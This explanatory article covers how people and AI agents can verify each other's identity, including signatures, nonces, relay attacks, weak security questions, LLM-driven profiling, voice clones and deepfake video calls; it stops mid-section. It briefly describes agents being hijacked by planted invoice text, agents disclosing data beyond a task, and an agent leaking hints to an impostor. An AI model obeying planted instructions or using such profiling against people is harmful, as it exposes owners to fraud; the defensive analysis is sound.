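# How people and AI agents can verify each other's identity when outputs can be faked

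## What is being verified when a person and an AI agent check each other's identity?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or messages rather than only answering questions. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. When a person and an agent verify each other's identity, each checks whether the other is who, or what, it appears to be. People have long verified identity with passwords, signatures, identity papers and familiar voices. Several of these methods worked because imitation took effort, and software that produces text, speech, images and documents on request has removed much of that effort.

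Suppose the owner of a small import business uses an agent that can read her email and pay from the company account. The agent receives a message in her name with instructions to pay a supplier €4,800 today, into the supplier's new bank account. It has little besides the text to judge where the message came from. She may have written it, or someone who broke into her email may have, or the words may come from an invoice that a stranger planted to take over the agent. A minute later, she reads "Payment sent" on her phone. The app carries the name of the assistant she pays for, but the reply could come from a cheaper model under that name, from the right model with altered instructions, or from a copycat app that never had access to the account.

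The agent checks its principal's identity, and the principal separately checks the agent's. Passing one check does nothing for the other. Ordinary web connections work the same way. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, the browser authenticates the bank's server, but the server need not authenticate the browser, as the *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, explains. The bank must still ask the user to log in because the encrypted connection doesn't show who the user is. NIST calls a session mutually authenticated only when both sides have proved their identities.

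A failure to verify one party can cause a failure to verify the other. If the owner types her code word into a copycat app, whoever runs the app can repeat it to the real agent and pose as her. This is phishing with a fake agent instead of a fake bank website. The bank that receives the payment order also needs to check whose agent sent it.

### Who is asking, and what they may ask for

Authentication means checking that a party is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, treats authorisation as the central question for any service. The service must decide whether a particular agent may take a particular action for a particular party at that moment. To do this, it has to authenticate both the agent software and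 the human user.

Suppose an agent is certain that a message approving a payment came from the firm's bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper may approve payments only up to €1,000, the agent should still refuse a larger one.

*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) draws finer distinctions. It is one person's draft, submitted to the body that writes internet standards, and has no official standing, but its list of confusions is useful. Who authorised a task, which running agent is acting, what authority the agent received and what evidence exists afterwards are separate claims. A valid company identifier does not show that a particular live agent is at work, an unbroken session does not show that anyone delegated authority, and a record of an action does not show that anyone allowed it. The "Payment sent" message the owner received is such a record. Even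 if it comes from the right agent, it is evidence that the agent reported a payment, and she would have to check the bank account to learn more.

### Five things "the same AI" can mean

When an owner asks whether she is talking to "her" AI, she could be asking about the provider, the model's weights, the version, the configuration or the running instance, and confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others.

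The provider is whoever runs the model and sells or gives access to it, which may not be the developer, the company that trained it. For example, Anthropic trains the Claude models, but customers can also reach them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Confirming that a model is Claude therefore doesn't confirm that Anthropic is running it.

Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model turns input into output. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why they don't work like a fingerprint. A fingerprint belongs to one body, but anyone who has the weights can copy them and run many instances at once. At the level of the model, all those instances are the same thing, however differently they behave in use.

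A model's name does not always identify a single version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated model gets a new ID. Some older models also have a short alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot, so the same alias can refer to different weights at different times. Even under a fixed ID, the system around the model can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the sampling step that picks each word. Anthropic warns that such updates occasionally alter behaviour slightly while the weights stay the same, so a user who notices different answers has not shown that the model changed.

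Product names identify a model even less precisely. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new version of that model for Chat only and left the version behind Work and Codex unchanged, so one name covered two versions at the same time. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 offer the same capabilities under two names, but Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations that have passed its verification programmes, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

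The model can even change partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automated safety checks flag some requests to a Fable model, and the Claude app can then rerun the request on a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Even with this disclosure, the switches caused trouble for professional testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators running a test of long tasks found work switching from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 midway, with the switch recorded in a separate log event and not in the response. Somebody reading only the responses could have credited them all to Fable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the Opus answers, which produced a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, published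 two sets of scores, one with the Opus answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. When a provider hides such a swap, it is called model substitution.

Configuration covers the tools an agent can use and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the Claude apps start every conversation with one, and that the company's occasional revisions to it do not reach customers who build on the model through its programming interface. The same weights can therefore start from different instructions depending on whether the user reaches them through an app or the programming interface. For the import business, this layer probably matters most. If an agent has the right weights but an added line tells it to pay a certain account without asking, it is not her agent in any sense she cares about.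 Otsuka and colleagues likewise place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without changing the model itself.

That leaves the running instance, with whatever memory it has. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies. In the abstract of a talk at Caltech, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that what people talk to is best understood as something tied to one conversation's thread of memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. Products have since extended memory beyond a single conversation. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that since August 2026, Claude's memory has worked across its chat product and Cowork, and users can edit or delete what it holds. An agent that recalls last month's quarrel with the supplier has therefore shown only that it can read the memory,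 because a different model with the same access would recall the quarrel too.

### Four kinds of evidence

Security engineers traditionally sort evidence of identity into something a party knows, such as a password; something it has, such as a phone or a key; and something it is, such as a fingerprint. NIST classes behaviour, such as typing rhythm or mouse movement, as biometric, along with faces and fingerprints. With AI it makes sense to treat behaviour as a fourth kind of evidence, because a model has no face, and how it answers is most of what an outsider can observe.

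All four have an equivalent for agents. An agent can know a phrase that its owner chose during set-up, and the software around it can hold a key. The agent itself consists of weights, code and the machine they run on, none of which the owner can see from her phone. She can see how it behaves, including its style, refusals and typical mistakes, but its behavior can vary. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs for identical inputs.

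Generative AI has done the most damage to evidence that reaches the checker as a likeness, such as a voice on the line, a face on a screen, a familiar way of writing, or a scan of an invoice or passport. A passport sent by email is a picture that an image generator could have made, though people tend to count a passport as something the sender holds. A model's manner can also be imitated, since anyone can instruct one model to answer in the style of another. Evidence based on knowledge is less secure when the facts have been published, because a language model can gather and sort them quickly, but a random word that nobody wrote down is as hard to find as before. Keys are the least affected, because fluent writing and a perfect voice don't help anyone produce a signature without the key.

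NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* is a cautious standard that now puts little weight on likeness. It bars voice comparison, allows other biometrics only together with a physical device that the person holds, and requires face recognition systems to try to detect fakes. A biometric system must wrongly match no more than one impostor in 10,000, but that limit covers only impostors who don't try to look like someone else. For deliberate fakes, the standard recommends an acceptance rate of no more than 7 per cent.

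### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short, fixed-length value calculated from data of any length. Changing one character of the data changes the hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the data, or find two different inputs with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, anyone with a copy of the file can check that it is identical to the developer's. The hash covers only the weights, so it can't show what system prompt was added later.

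A shared secret is a word, number or key that both sides know in advance and nobody else is meant to know. It is simple to use, but because both sides hold it, anyone who steals it from either side can pose as the other, and in a later dispute an outsider cannot tell which of the two wrote a message.

Public-key cryptography removes that problem by using two related numbers. The owner keeps the private key to herself and gives the public key to everyone. Her device calculates a digital signature from the private key and a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If someone changes €4,800 to €48,000 in the message, the check fails. A valid signature establishes that someone used the private key to sign those exact words, but not that she was holding the device.

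A valid signature also doesn't show when the owner signed. NIST states that digital signatures don't protect against replay, in which an attacker presents a genuine old message as new. An eavesdropper who copies a signed payment order on Monday can send it again on Tuesday, and the signature will still be valid. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used only once. The agent sends a fresh nonce and accepts the order only if the signed reply contains it, so on Tuesday it would reject Monday's reply. The nonce should also be unpredictable, because otherwise an attacker could work out Tuesday's number in advance and trick the owner into signing it early.

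A relay attack gets past the nonce. The attacker opens a conversation with the real agent, receives the fresh number, passes it to the owner through the copycat app and sends her answer back to the agent. The answer passes the check because it is genuine and new, even though the request came from the attacker.

### Three tests for any piece of evidence

These attacks suggest three questions to ask about any proof of identity. Can an outsider guess it or look it up? Can someone who sees it once use it again? Is it valid only for this request?

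How easily an attacker can guess a secret depends on the number of possibilities and how many tries the checker allows. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used on its own, but accepts a random six-digit code because the checker must block repeated failures. NIST allows at most 100 failures in a row, which gives an attacker about one chance in 10,000 of guessing the right code out of a million. An attacker may not need to guess the name of someone's first pet if the owner has posted about it, and NIST forbids services from prompting people with such questions when they choose a password.

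Even a password that nobody could guess can be copied and reused, because it is the same every time. A one-time code from a phone app is harder to reuse because it works only once, but typing it does not bind it to one session. NIST therefore does not count hand-typed codes as phishing-resistant, since a fake site can pass the code to the real one while it is still valid.

For moving money, tying the proof to a session is not enough either, because a genuine session can still carry a false order. European payment law ties the proof to the individual payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code be specific to both and become invalid if either changes. The payment company must also protect what the payer's screen displays, since a code tied to one payee doesn't help a payer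 whose screen shows another. If the import business had worked this way, an attacker who relayed the owner's approval could have made only the payment she had agreed to. The rule lets one code cover a batch of payments, which would suit an agent that makes many payments. The code is then specific to the total and the list of payees, but the text does not mention how the total is divided among them.

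Evidence can pass all three tests and the money can still go to a fraudster. This can happen if the fraudster sent the owner the message about the supplier's new bank account and she believed it. The order and the agent are then really hers, and the code matches the payee she approved, but the identity that needed checking was that of the person who sent the message.

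## How easily can the answers to security questions be guessed or looked up?

Security questions, such as "What was the name of your first pet?", use a person's answers about their life or tastes as proof of identity. Websites have mostly used them to let people back into an account after a forgotten password. An agent that doubts a message could also ask one. For example, the import business's agent could ask the sender which city she was born in before paying the €4,800. The right answer is weaker evidence of her identity if many other people could also give it.

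Many security questions ask for facts that are easy to obtain, especially since the rise of social media. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), a study of how services help users who have lost a login device, traces security researchers' criticism of the questions back to 2008, when a researcher named Rabkin made this point. Security questions were still a popular recovery method in 2023.

An attacker can guess the most common answer, look up the real one, or know the person well enough to answer correctly. Limiting wrong tries slows down guessing but doesn't stop someone who gets the answer right the first time.

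### Guessing the commonest answer

The best evidence about guessing comes from a Google study, *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), which analysed hundreds of millions of answers that Google's users had registered. It also used 2013 data on about 11 million account recovery attempts to measure how well people remember their answers.

They measured guessing without attacking anyone. For each question, they worked out what share of users had given each answer. If p₁ is the share who gave the commonest answer, p₂ the share who gave the next commonest, and so on, then an attacker who makes n guesses in that order succeeds with probability

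λₙ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This assumes that the attacker knows the order, so the researchers checked how hard it is to learn. A blog summary of the paper, also called *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2016), says they paid 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site to answer two of the questions. This took less than a day and cost $100, and the resulting list was very effective for guessing the answers of Google's users. For questions about names, they collected 100 million names from public Facebook data.

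Pizza was the most common favourite food among English speakers, and a single guess would be right for 19.7 per cent of them. That is about as hard as guessing a word that a computer has picked at random from a list of five. The answers to other questions were easy to guess in particular languages, because a country may have a few very large cities or a few very common names. *New Research*, Google's own account of the study (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), reports that ten guesses would find the city of birth of 39 per cent of Korean speakers and the favourite food of 43 per cent. Ten guesses would also find the first teacher's name for nearly 24 per cent of Arabic speakers and the father's middle name for 21 per cent of Spanish speakers.

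These figures were worse than researchers had expected. Five years earlier, The Register's *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (2010) reported that Bonneau and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh had estimated a one in 80 chance of guessing an answer such as a mother's maiden name within three tries. They based the estimate on 270 million pairs of first and last names from Facebook. The Google data showed that real answers are easier to guess than the spread of surnames in the population would suggest.

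Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 English-speaking users who all chose the favourite food question, and the right answer is enough to open an account. At a 19.7% success rate, guessing "pizza" once on each account opens about 197 of them. Locking accounts after three wrong answers would not prevent this, because the attacker guesses only once per account. The 2010 paper *What's in a Name?* calls an attacker who will accept anyone's account a trawling attacker, as opposed to a targeted attacker, who wants a particular person's account.

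If each account is instead protected by a random 128-bit value, a typical size for a cryptographic key, all 2¹²⁸ possible values are equally likely, so no guess is better than another. Ten guesses succeed with probability 10 ÷ 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁸. An attacker who made ten guesses at each of a billion accounts would have a chance of about 3 in 10²⁹ of opening any of them.

The figure of 197 accounts measures how easily the answer can be guessed, not how many accounts thieves would steal. Bonneau and colleagues point out that most companies limit the number of guesses per account and per internet address, and that at Google a correct answer was not enough to recover an account.

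### Forgotten and false answers

Besides being weak, the answers are often forgotten. Among Google's English-speaking users in the United States, 40 per cent could not give their own answer when they needed it, while more than 80 per cent succeeded with a code sent by text message and nearly 75 per cent with a code sent by email. The success rate for security questions was even lower among French users, at 44 per cent.

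Users' recall of their answers also fell with time. For favourite food, the success rate was 74 per cent after one month, 53 per cent after three months and 47 per cent after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*. One reason is that a person's favourite food can change.

The questions that are harder to guess tend to be harder to remember, as these figures for English-speaking users show:

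| Question | Attacker's chance of guessing | Users who recalled the answer |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 6.9% in ten guesses | 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% in ten guesses | 74% |
| Both of these together | 1% in ten guesses | 59% |
| Frequent flyer number | 4.2% in one guess | 9% |

The row for two questions together is a calculation, since Google never asked more than one. Its figures are the products of the single-question figures: 0.069 × 0.146 is about 0.01, and 0.79 × 0.74 is about 0.58. The calculation therefore seems to allow the attacker ten tries at each question separately. A service that revealed only whether the pair of answers was right would resist guessing better, but it would still turn away about four in ten real users.

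A single guess at the frequent flyer number matches 4.2 per cent of users, even though an airline gives every customer a different number. This is because many people don't answer truthfully. Some of the registered "phone numbers", for example, did not have a plausible number of digits. In a survey by Bonneau and colleagues, 37 per cent of those who admitted giving false answers said they had done so to make them harder to guess. But people invent answers in similar ways, so the false answers were on the whole easier to guess than true ones would have been. They were also harder to remember.

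An invented answer is safer only if it is unpredictable. A long random string in place of a phone number would stop both guessing and lookup, but the user would have to store it, as with a password.

### Looking the answer up, or knowing the person

In 2008 someone broke into the Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then a US vice-presidential candidate. Two of the account's security questions asked for her date of birth and where she had met her husband, according to Bonneau and colleagues. For a politician in a national campaign, both answers are in public records or press coverage. *Statistical Attacks on Personal Knowledge Questions* (Bonneau, 2010) notes that Twitter executives lost accounts in a similar way soon afterwards.

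Ordinary people are in public records too. In a 2005 paper, *Messin' with Texas*, Virgil Griffith and Markus Jakobsson showed how to work out the mother's maiden name of millions of Texans from public records alone. Banks had long treated that name as a secret. A marriage record gives the bride's surname before the wedding, and a birth record gives the child's surname and place of birth. When only a few couples with that surname married in the area, the child's mother is probably one of the brides. Sometimes those brides all have the same maiden name, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is the mother.

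Some services instead ask about a person's credit history, such as the amount of an old loan or a previous address. People can't choose an easily guessed answer to these questions, and the answers are not on social media. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, used such questions on a website where taxpayers could download their past tax records. In May 2015 it disclosed that criminals who already had victims' social security numbers, birth dates and addresses from other sources had also been able to answer the credit questions and pass the check. The agency first estimated that about 100,000 taxpayers were affected and later raised the number to more than 700,000.

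The breach exposed a problem with all record-based questions. The company that supplies the answers holds them for millions of people, and so may lenders, data brokers and anyone who has stolen their files. A thief with the file may well answer more accurately than the taxpayer, who might have to remember how much she borrowed for a car nine years ago.

Friends, relatives and colleagues can often guess answers without looking up any records. *It's No Secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that the four largest webmail services were using at the time. Participants answered the questions, and their acquaintances then tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email password guessed 17 per cent of the answers correctly. The participants forgot 20 per cent of their own answers within six months.

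For a small business, the most realistic threat may be someone who knows the owner. A former bookkeeper of the import business might know the owner's birthplace, school and dog's name, and would also know which supplier was waiting for money.

### What language models add to looking answers up

Looking up answers used to take a person's time, so it made sense for a vice-presidential candidate but not for a thousand strangers with a few hundred euros each. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) express the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Attackers used to choose between studying one valuable target closely and doing the same crude thing to millions of people. A language model that can read about each victim separately lets them study millions of people closely. One of the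 paper's examples is guessing the answers to security questions. The model gathers facts about a person from social media, then proposes that person's most likely answers. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued that this would work, but did not test it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since tested the fact-gathering in *Profiling for Pennies*. They built an agent that starts from a person's full name and employer or university and searches the web for everything else, and tried it on 30 consenting computer scientists. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, 93 per cent of them correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and made no errors, but found only about 15 facts. Models without web search got almost nothing right, so the agent's facts came from the web rather than from the model's training data.

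Computer scientists are easy subjects because they leave a lot of traces online, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of them. It worked out the location of one volunteer's family home and the weekly journey there from the places and times attached to posts about cafés and restaurants, although no single post contained that information.

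People say more about themselves when they write under a made-up name, and models can read those posts too. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built a group of cooperating agents that infers personal facts from a user's posts. On synthetic posts, the system with GPT-5 inferred the writer's place of birth correctly 94.8 per cent of the time. In a separate test on real Twitter accounts, profiling one user took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 at GPT-4's prices, while a person would have needed about an hour.

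To use such posts against the owner of a particular account, an attacker must first find out which posts the owner wrote. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this kind of matching in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). In one experiment, they removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News, then gave what remained to an agent with web search. The agent named 67 per cent of the users correctly, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

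The opposite direction matters more for security questions, because the attacker already knows whose account he wants. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Set to answer only when very confident, so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, their system still found 45 per cent of the accounts. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1 per cent. The users in both experiments had publicly linked their accounts before the researchers removed the links, so people who want to stay anonymous are probably harder to find.

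None of these experiments involved answering anyone's actual security questions. A profile that is 92 per cent correct may cover mostly jobs, publications and hobbies, and omit a first pet. The results therefore provide the strongest evidence about questions on cities, schools and employers, and little evidence about questions whose answers a person has never written down.

Still, the attack costs so little that it doesn't need to succeed often. If a $3 profile contained the required answer only one time in five, the attacker would pay about $15 for each account he could get into, and the account in the example is about to send €4,800. These prices also come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. An ordinary person's birthplace is now about as easy to find as a politician's was in 2008.

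### The American rule, and the case for keeping the questions

NIST published its current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. They set requirements for US government services, and many private companies also follow them. The guidelines bar services from prompting for security questions when a user chooses a password, and they leave such questions off the list of acceptable secrets. NIST removed the questions in the previous edition because it recognised that they are really passwords, and often very weak ones, according to its *Change Log*.

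By that reasoning, NIST's password rules would apply to the answers, and hardly any would pass. Services must reject passwords that appear on a list of common or expected values, and "pizza" would be near the top of such a list for favourite foods. The 15-character minimum also rules out the names of most cities and nearly all pets. For people who have lost access to an account, NIST instead provides for recovery codes, which users can save in advance and which each work only once.

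The best argument for security questions is that they need no equipment. *Security Strength Indicator in Fallback Authentication* (2017), a study of ways to get users to choose better answers, points out that recovery by text message requires a phone and recovery by email requires a second account. Someone who has lost both her phone and the paper with her recovery code still knows where she was born.

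Google's researchers concluded that an answer to a security question can still be useful, but only in combination with other signals. In 2015, Google used the questions only when neither a text message nor a backup email address worked.

We can use the figures for city of birth to estimate how much a weak signal adds. Suppose that, before asking, the checker thinks the person is equally likely to be the owner or a stranger who can only guess. The owner answers correctly 79 per cent of the time, and the stranger succeeds with ten guesses 6.9 per cent of the time. A right answer therefore raises the odds that the person is the owner from even to 79 to 6.9, or about 11 to 1. That is useful to a bank that also sees a familiar device in the usual place, but far too little to justify a payment by itself.

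A correct answer may be no evidence of identity when an attacker can look it up. If a language model finds the victim's birthplace 94.8 per cent of the time, as it did with the synthetic posts, the attacker is slightly more likely to answer correctly than the owner, who sometimes forgets the registered answer or spells it differently. The true figure is probably lower, because real victims leave fewer clues than the synthetic posts do. But the example shows that how much a correct answer proves depends on the kind of attacker.

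### When the checker is an agent

A website that asks a security question usually runs a simple program that compares the answer with the stored one, replies "right" or "wrong", and counts the failures. If the import business's agent did the check in conversation, each of these steps could go wrong.

The most obvious difficulty is counting failed attempts. *What's in a Name?* notes that whoever checks the answers must keep a count for each person. A language model doesn't do this reliably by itself. An impostor could try one answer by email in the morning and another in a new chat in the afternoon, and the second conversation may contain no record of the first. The software around the model has to keep the count across all channels and cut people off well before the 100 consecutive failures that NIST allows. Ten guesses at a Korean speaker's city of birth succeed 39 per cent of the time.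 But a limit of only one or two tries will lock out many real owners.

An agent can also reveal more than whether a guess is right. If an impostor says he can't remember which spelling he used and asks whether the city begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, a helpful agent might tell him. Each truthful yes-or-no reply can cut the remaining possibilities in half, so 20 replies are enough to pick out one answer from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A wrong guess at the whole answer eliminates only one possibility. NIST requires services to check the entire password and forbids them from storing a hint that a person can see before logging in. An agent would need the same restrictions in every conversation, including those that don't look like a login.

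The risk also depends on where the agent keeps the answer. NIST requires services to store passwords only as hashes, each calculated with random data added, so that a thief who steals the file must still guess each password separately. This helps less with security questions, because the thief can try every answer on a list of foods or cities. NIST therefore also recommends another step that uses a secret key stored elsewhere. An agent with "born in Rotterdam" written in its memory has none of these protections, and anyone who gets it to repeat that line has the answer.

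AI agents sometimes disclose information they shouldn't. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a tester questioned ten agents after they had worked on tasks. The agents disclosed data outside the scope of the task at rates of 17 to 58 per cent, and those that completed more tasks tended to disclose more. The test did not involve security questions, but an attacker could try to extract a registered answer from an agent in a similar way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, found that memory, retrieval and web access make an agent much easier to attack than a model on its own.

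A separate program can keep the registered answer away from the model by comparing the answers, counting the failures and reporting to the agent only whether the person passed. But the agent may have the same fact from another source. The owner's agent reads her email, which probably includes a scan of her passport showing her place of birth. It may also have picked up personal facts from conversation. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what AI systems produced about people from their conversations. Information about interests received a score of 5 or 6 in 86 per cent of cases, and information about place of origin in 50 per cent. A favourite food is therefore a particularly poor choice for a security question, because it is easy to guess and people are likely to mention it when they ask an assistant for a recipe.

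Instead of using a registered answer, the agent could make up a new question from its memory, such as "Which supplier did we complain to last month, and about what?" The answer is not in any public record, no answer is common enough to be a good guess, and the agent can ask something different next time. A stranger with a profile of the owner from the web would probably fail. But the most likely impostor in the example is someone who has broken into her email, and he can search the mailbox for the complaint before he replies. The former bookkeeper may also know the answer, since the complaint could have been part of the bookkeeper's work.

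## Can a code word, a voice or a live video call prove who is speaking?

A code word is a shared secret that people can say aloud. If the owner and her bookkeeper choose one at random in person and never write it down, an impostor can't find it by searching her mailbox or researching her life. If they draw it from a list of 10,000 words, a caller who gets one try has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it, and a second word makes that one in 100 million. A personal word, such as the dog's name, is as weak as the answer to a security question because an impostor may be able to look it up.

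In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. Its notice warned of criminals who use AI-generated audio to get into bank accounts and who impersonate company executives in live video chats. The FBI also told people to look for small flaws in images, such as distorted hands. Unlike a code word, that check becomes less useful as AI software improves.

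Like a password, a code word is useless once anyone else learns it. Someone nearby may overhear it, or a thief may read it in a chat. An impostor can also call one of the two people who share the word, pose as the other, and ask for it as proof of identity. The person making a request should therefore be the one who says the word. The two people can also keep a numbered list of words and cross each one off after use, so that nobody can reuse a word they overhear, but they have to keep the list safe.

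A code word is harder to keep secret when an agent takes the call. The agent may keep a transcript, and anyone who can read it or get the agent to quote it can learn the word. A separate program, like the one for security questions, should check the word and remove it from the transcript before the agent sees it.

### The question that exposed a false Ferrari chief

In 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the profile picture showed Vigna in front of the Ferrari logo, and the sender claimed that Italy's market regulator already knew about a transaction. On a follow-up call, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of a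 book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call then ended abruptly, according to Fortune (2024).

Unlike most security questions, this one was hard to look up or guess. It was about a private exchange only days old, and there are far more books to guess from than favourite foods. The executive asked without warning, so the caller had no time to search for the answer. Nobody would need to ask the same question again, so it wouldn't have mattered if someone had overheard the answer.

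The question might have failed if Vigna had recommended the book by email and the caller had been reading his mail. An honest person can also forget a title, although the real Vigna would presumably have offered some other proof. A bigger weakness is that the executive asked only after becoming suspicious, and a better clone might not have raised suspicion. A company should therefore require such a question for every unusual payment, however normal the caller sounds.

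### How well people recognise cloned voices

Waiting for a voice to sound wrong works only if people can hear the difference, and often they can't. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who had to say whether both clips came from the same person. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a similar test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person":

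| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine clips of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A genuine clip and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine clips of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

Genuine pairs probably scored lower in the second test because the clips came from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies from one occasion to the next. When Tang and Groh took both clips from a single recording, 91 per cent of responses were "same person".

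Their figures give a rough idea of how much a familiar-sounding voice proves. Suppose a call is equally likely to come from the voice's owner or from someone using a clone of it, and the listener thinks it sounds like her. The odds that it is her rise from even to only about 1.2 to 1 (69 to 59). If the impostor would instead be someone with a similar voice and no software, the odds rise to about 2.7 to 1 (69 to 26).

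In most of these trials, the listeners didn't know the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another study from 2025, suggests that friends and partners may do better because they remember the real voice in detail. There is little evidence on this, and some is discouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which participants correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 per cent of cases.

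People also reject genuine voices, and do so more often than before. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game, with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of the genuine clips, down from 72.7 per cent. Fakes from commercial services, which fraudsters can easily obtain, were the hardest to spot and were recognised 61.3 per cent of the time.

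About half the clips in the game were fake, but fake calls are rare on most phone lines. If one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, a listener with these error rates would have a 71 per cent chance of catching it, but would also wrongly suspect about 359 of the other 999 callers.

Practice helps a little. Players saw the right answer after every clip. Their accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15 rounds. In a 2026 experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

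### Automatic voice detectors

Software can do much better than people in favourable conditions. The firm Podonos tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them fake, and keeps the answers private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the winning company, report the October 2026 results for 28 detectors in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. The company's two models made three errors each. Some other commercial products did far worse at their default settings. Hive's detector missed 30.5 per cent of the fakes, and Reality Defender's flagged as fake 53.7 per cent of the genuine clips it accepted for testing. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48 and 63 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

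The genuine clips in this test are recordings of people reading aloud, and Podonos had not yet published results for the versions that imitate phone lines. The winner's 99.93 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on actual calls.

Detectors can fail badly on recordings from everyday life. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 research detectors on clips of 180 public figures, taken from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. It reports each detector's equal error rate, which is the share of fakes it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine clips. The detectors scored between about 40 and 50 per cent, and guessing would score 50. One of them had scored only 0.15 per cent on a standard laboratory test from 2019. Training that detector on a different dataset reduced its error rate on the social media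 clips from 49 to 28 per cent, which is still far too high for approving payments.

An agent that takes calls might instead compare the caller's voice with a stored sample of the owner's, but a good clone would also match. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) examines a leading voice-comparison system that wrongly accepted only 0.01 per cent of genuine human voices. Clones from all three voice-cloning systems in the study passed it at high rates. These results support NIST's decision to bar voice comparison.

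### Asking the caller to do something difficult

Adding video doesn't prove who is speaking, because software can replace a face during a call. CNN reported in February 2024 that a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* and explain how such an attack works. A program takes the picture from the fraudster's webcam, swaps the face, and passes the result to the meeting software as if it came from an ordinary camera. The program can run on a consumer graphics card and may need only one public photo of the person being impersonated.

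On a live video call, a deepfake program must produce a new image many times a second, whatever the fraudster does. The other person can exploit this by asking the caller to do something the program handles badly. A random request also rules out a video made in advance.

Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) tested this idea in *GOTCHA* by filming 47 people doing eight tasks, such as turning the head, pressing a finger into the cheek or covering the face with a hand. They used three deepfake programs to put the other participants' faces on each person, producing more than 55,000 fake videos. These programs work best with a clear frontal view of a face. When a hand passes in front of the face, the program may draw the false face over it, so the hand seems to vanish.

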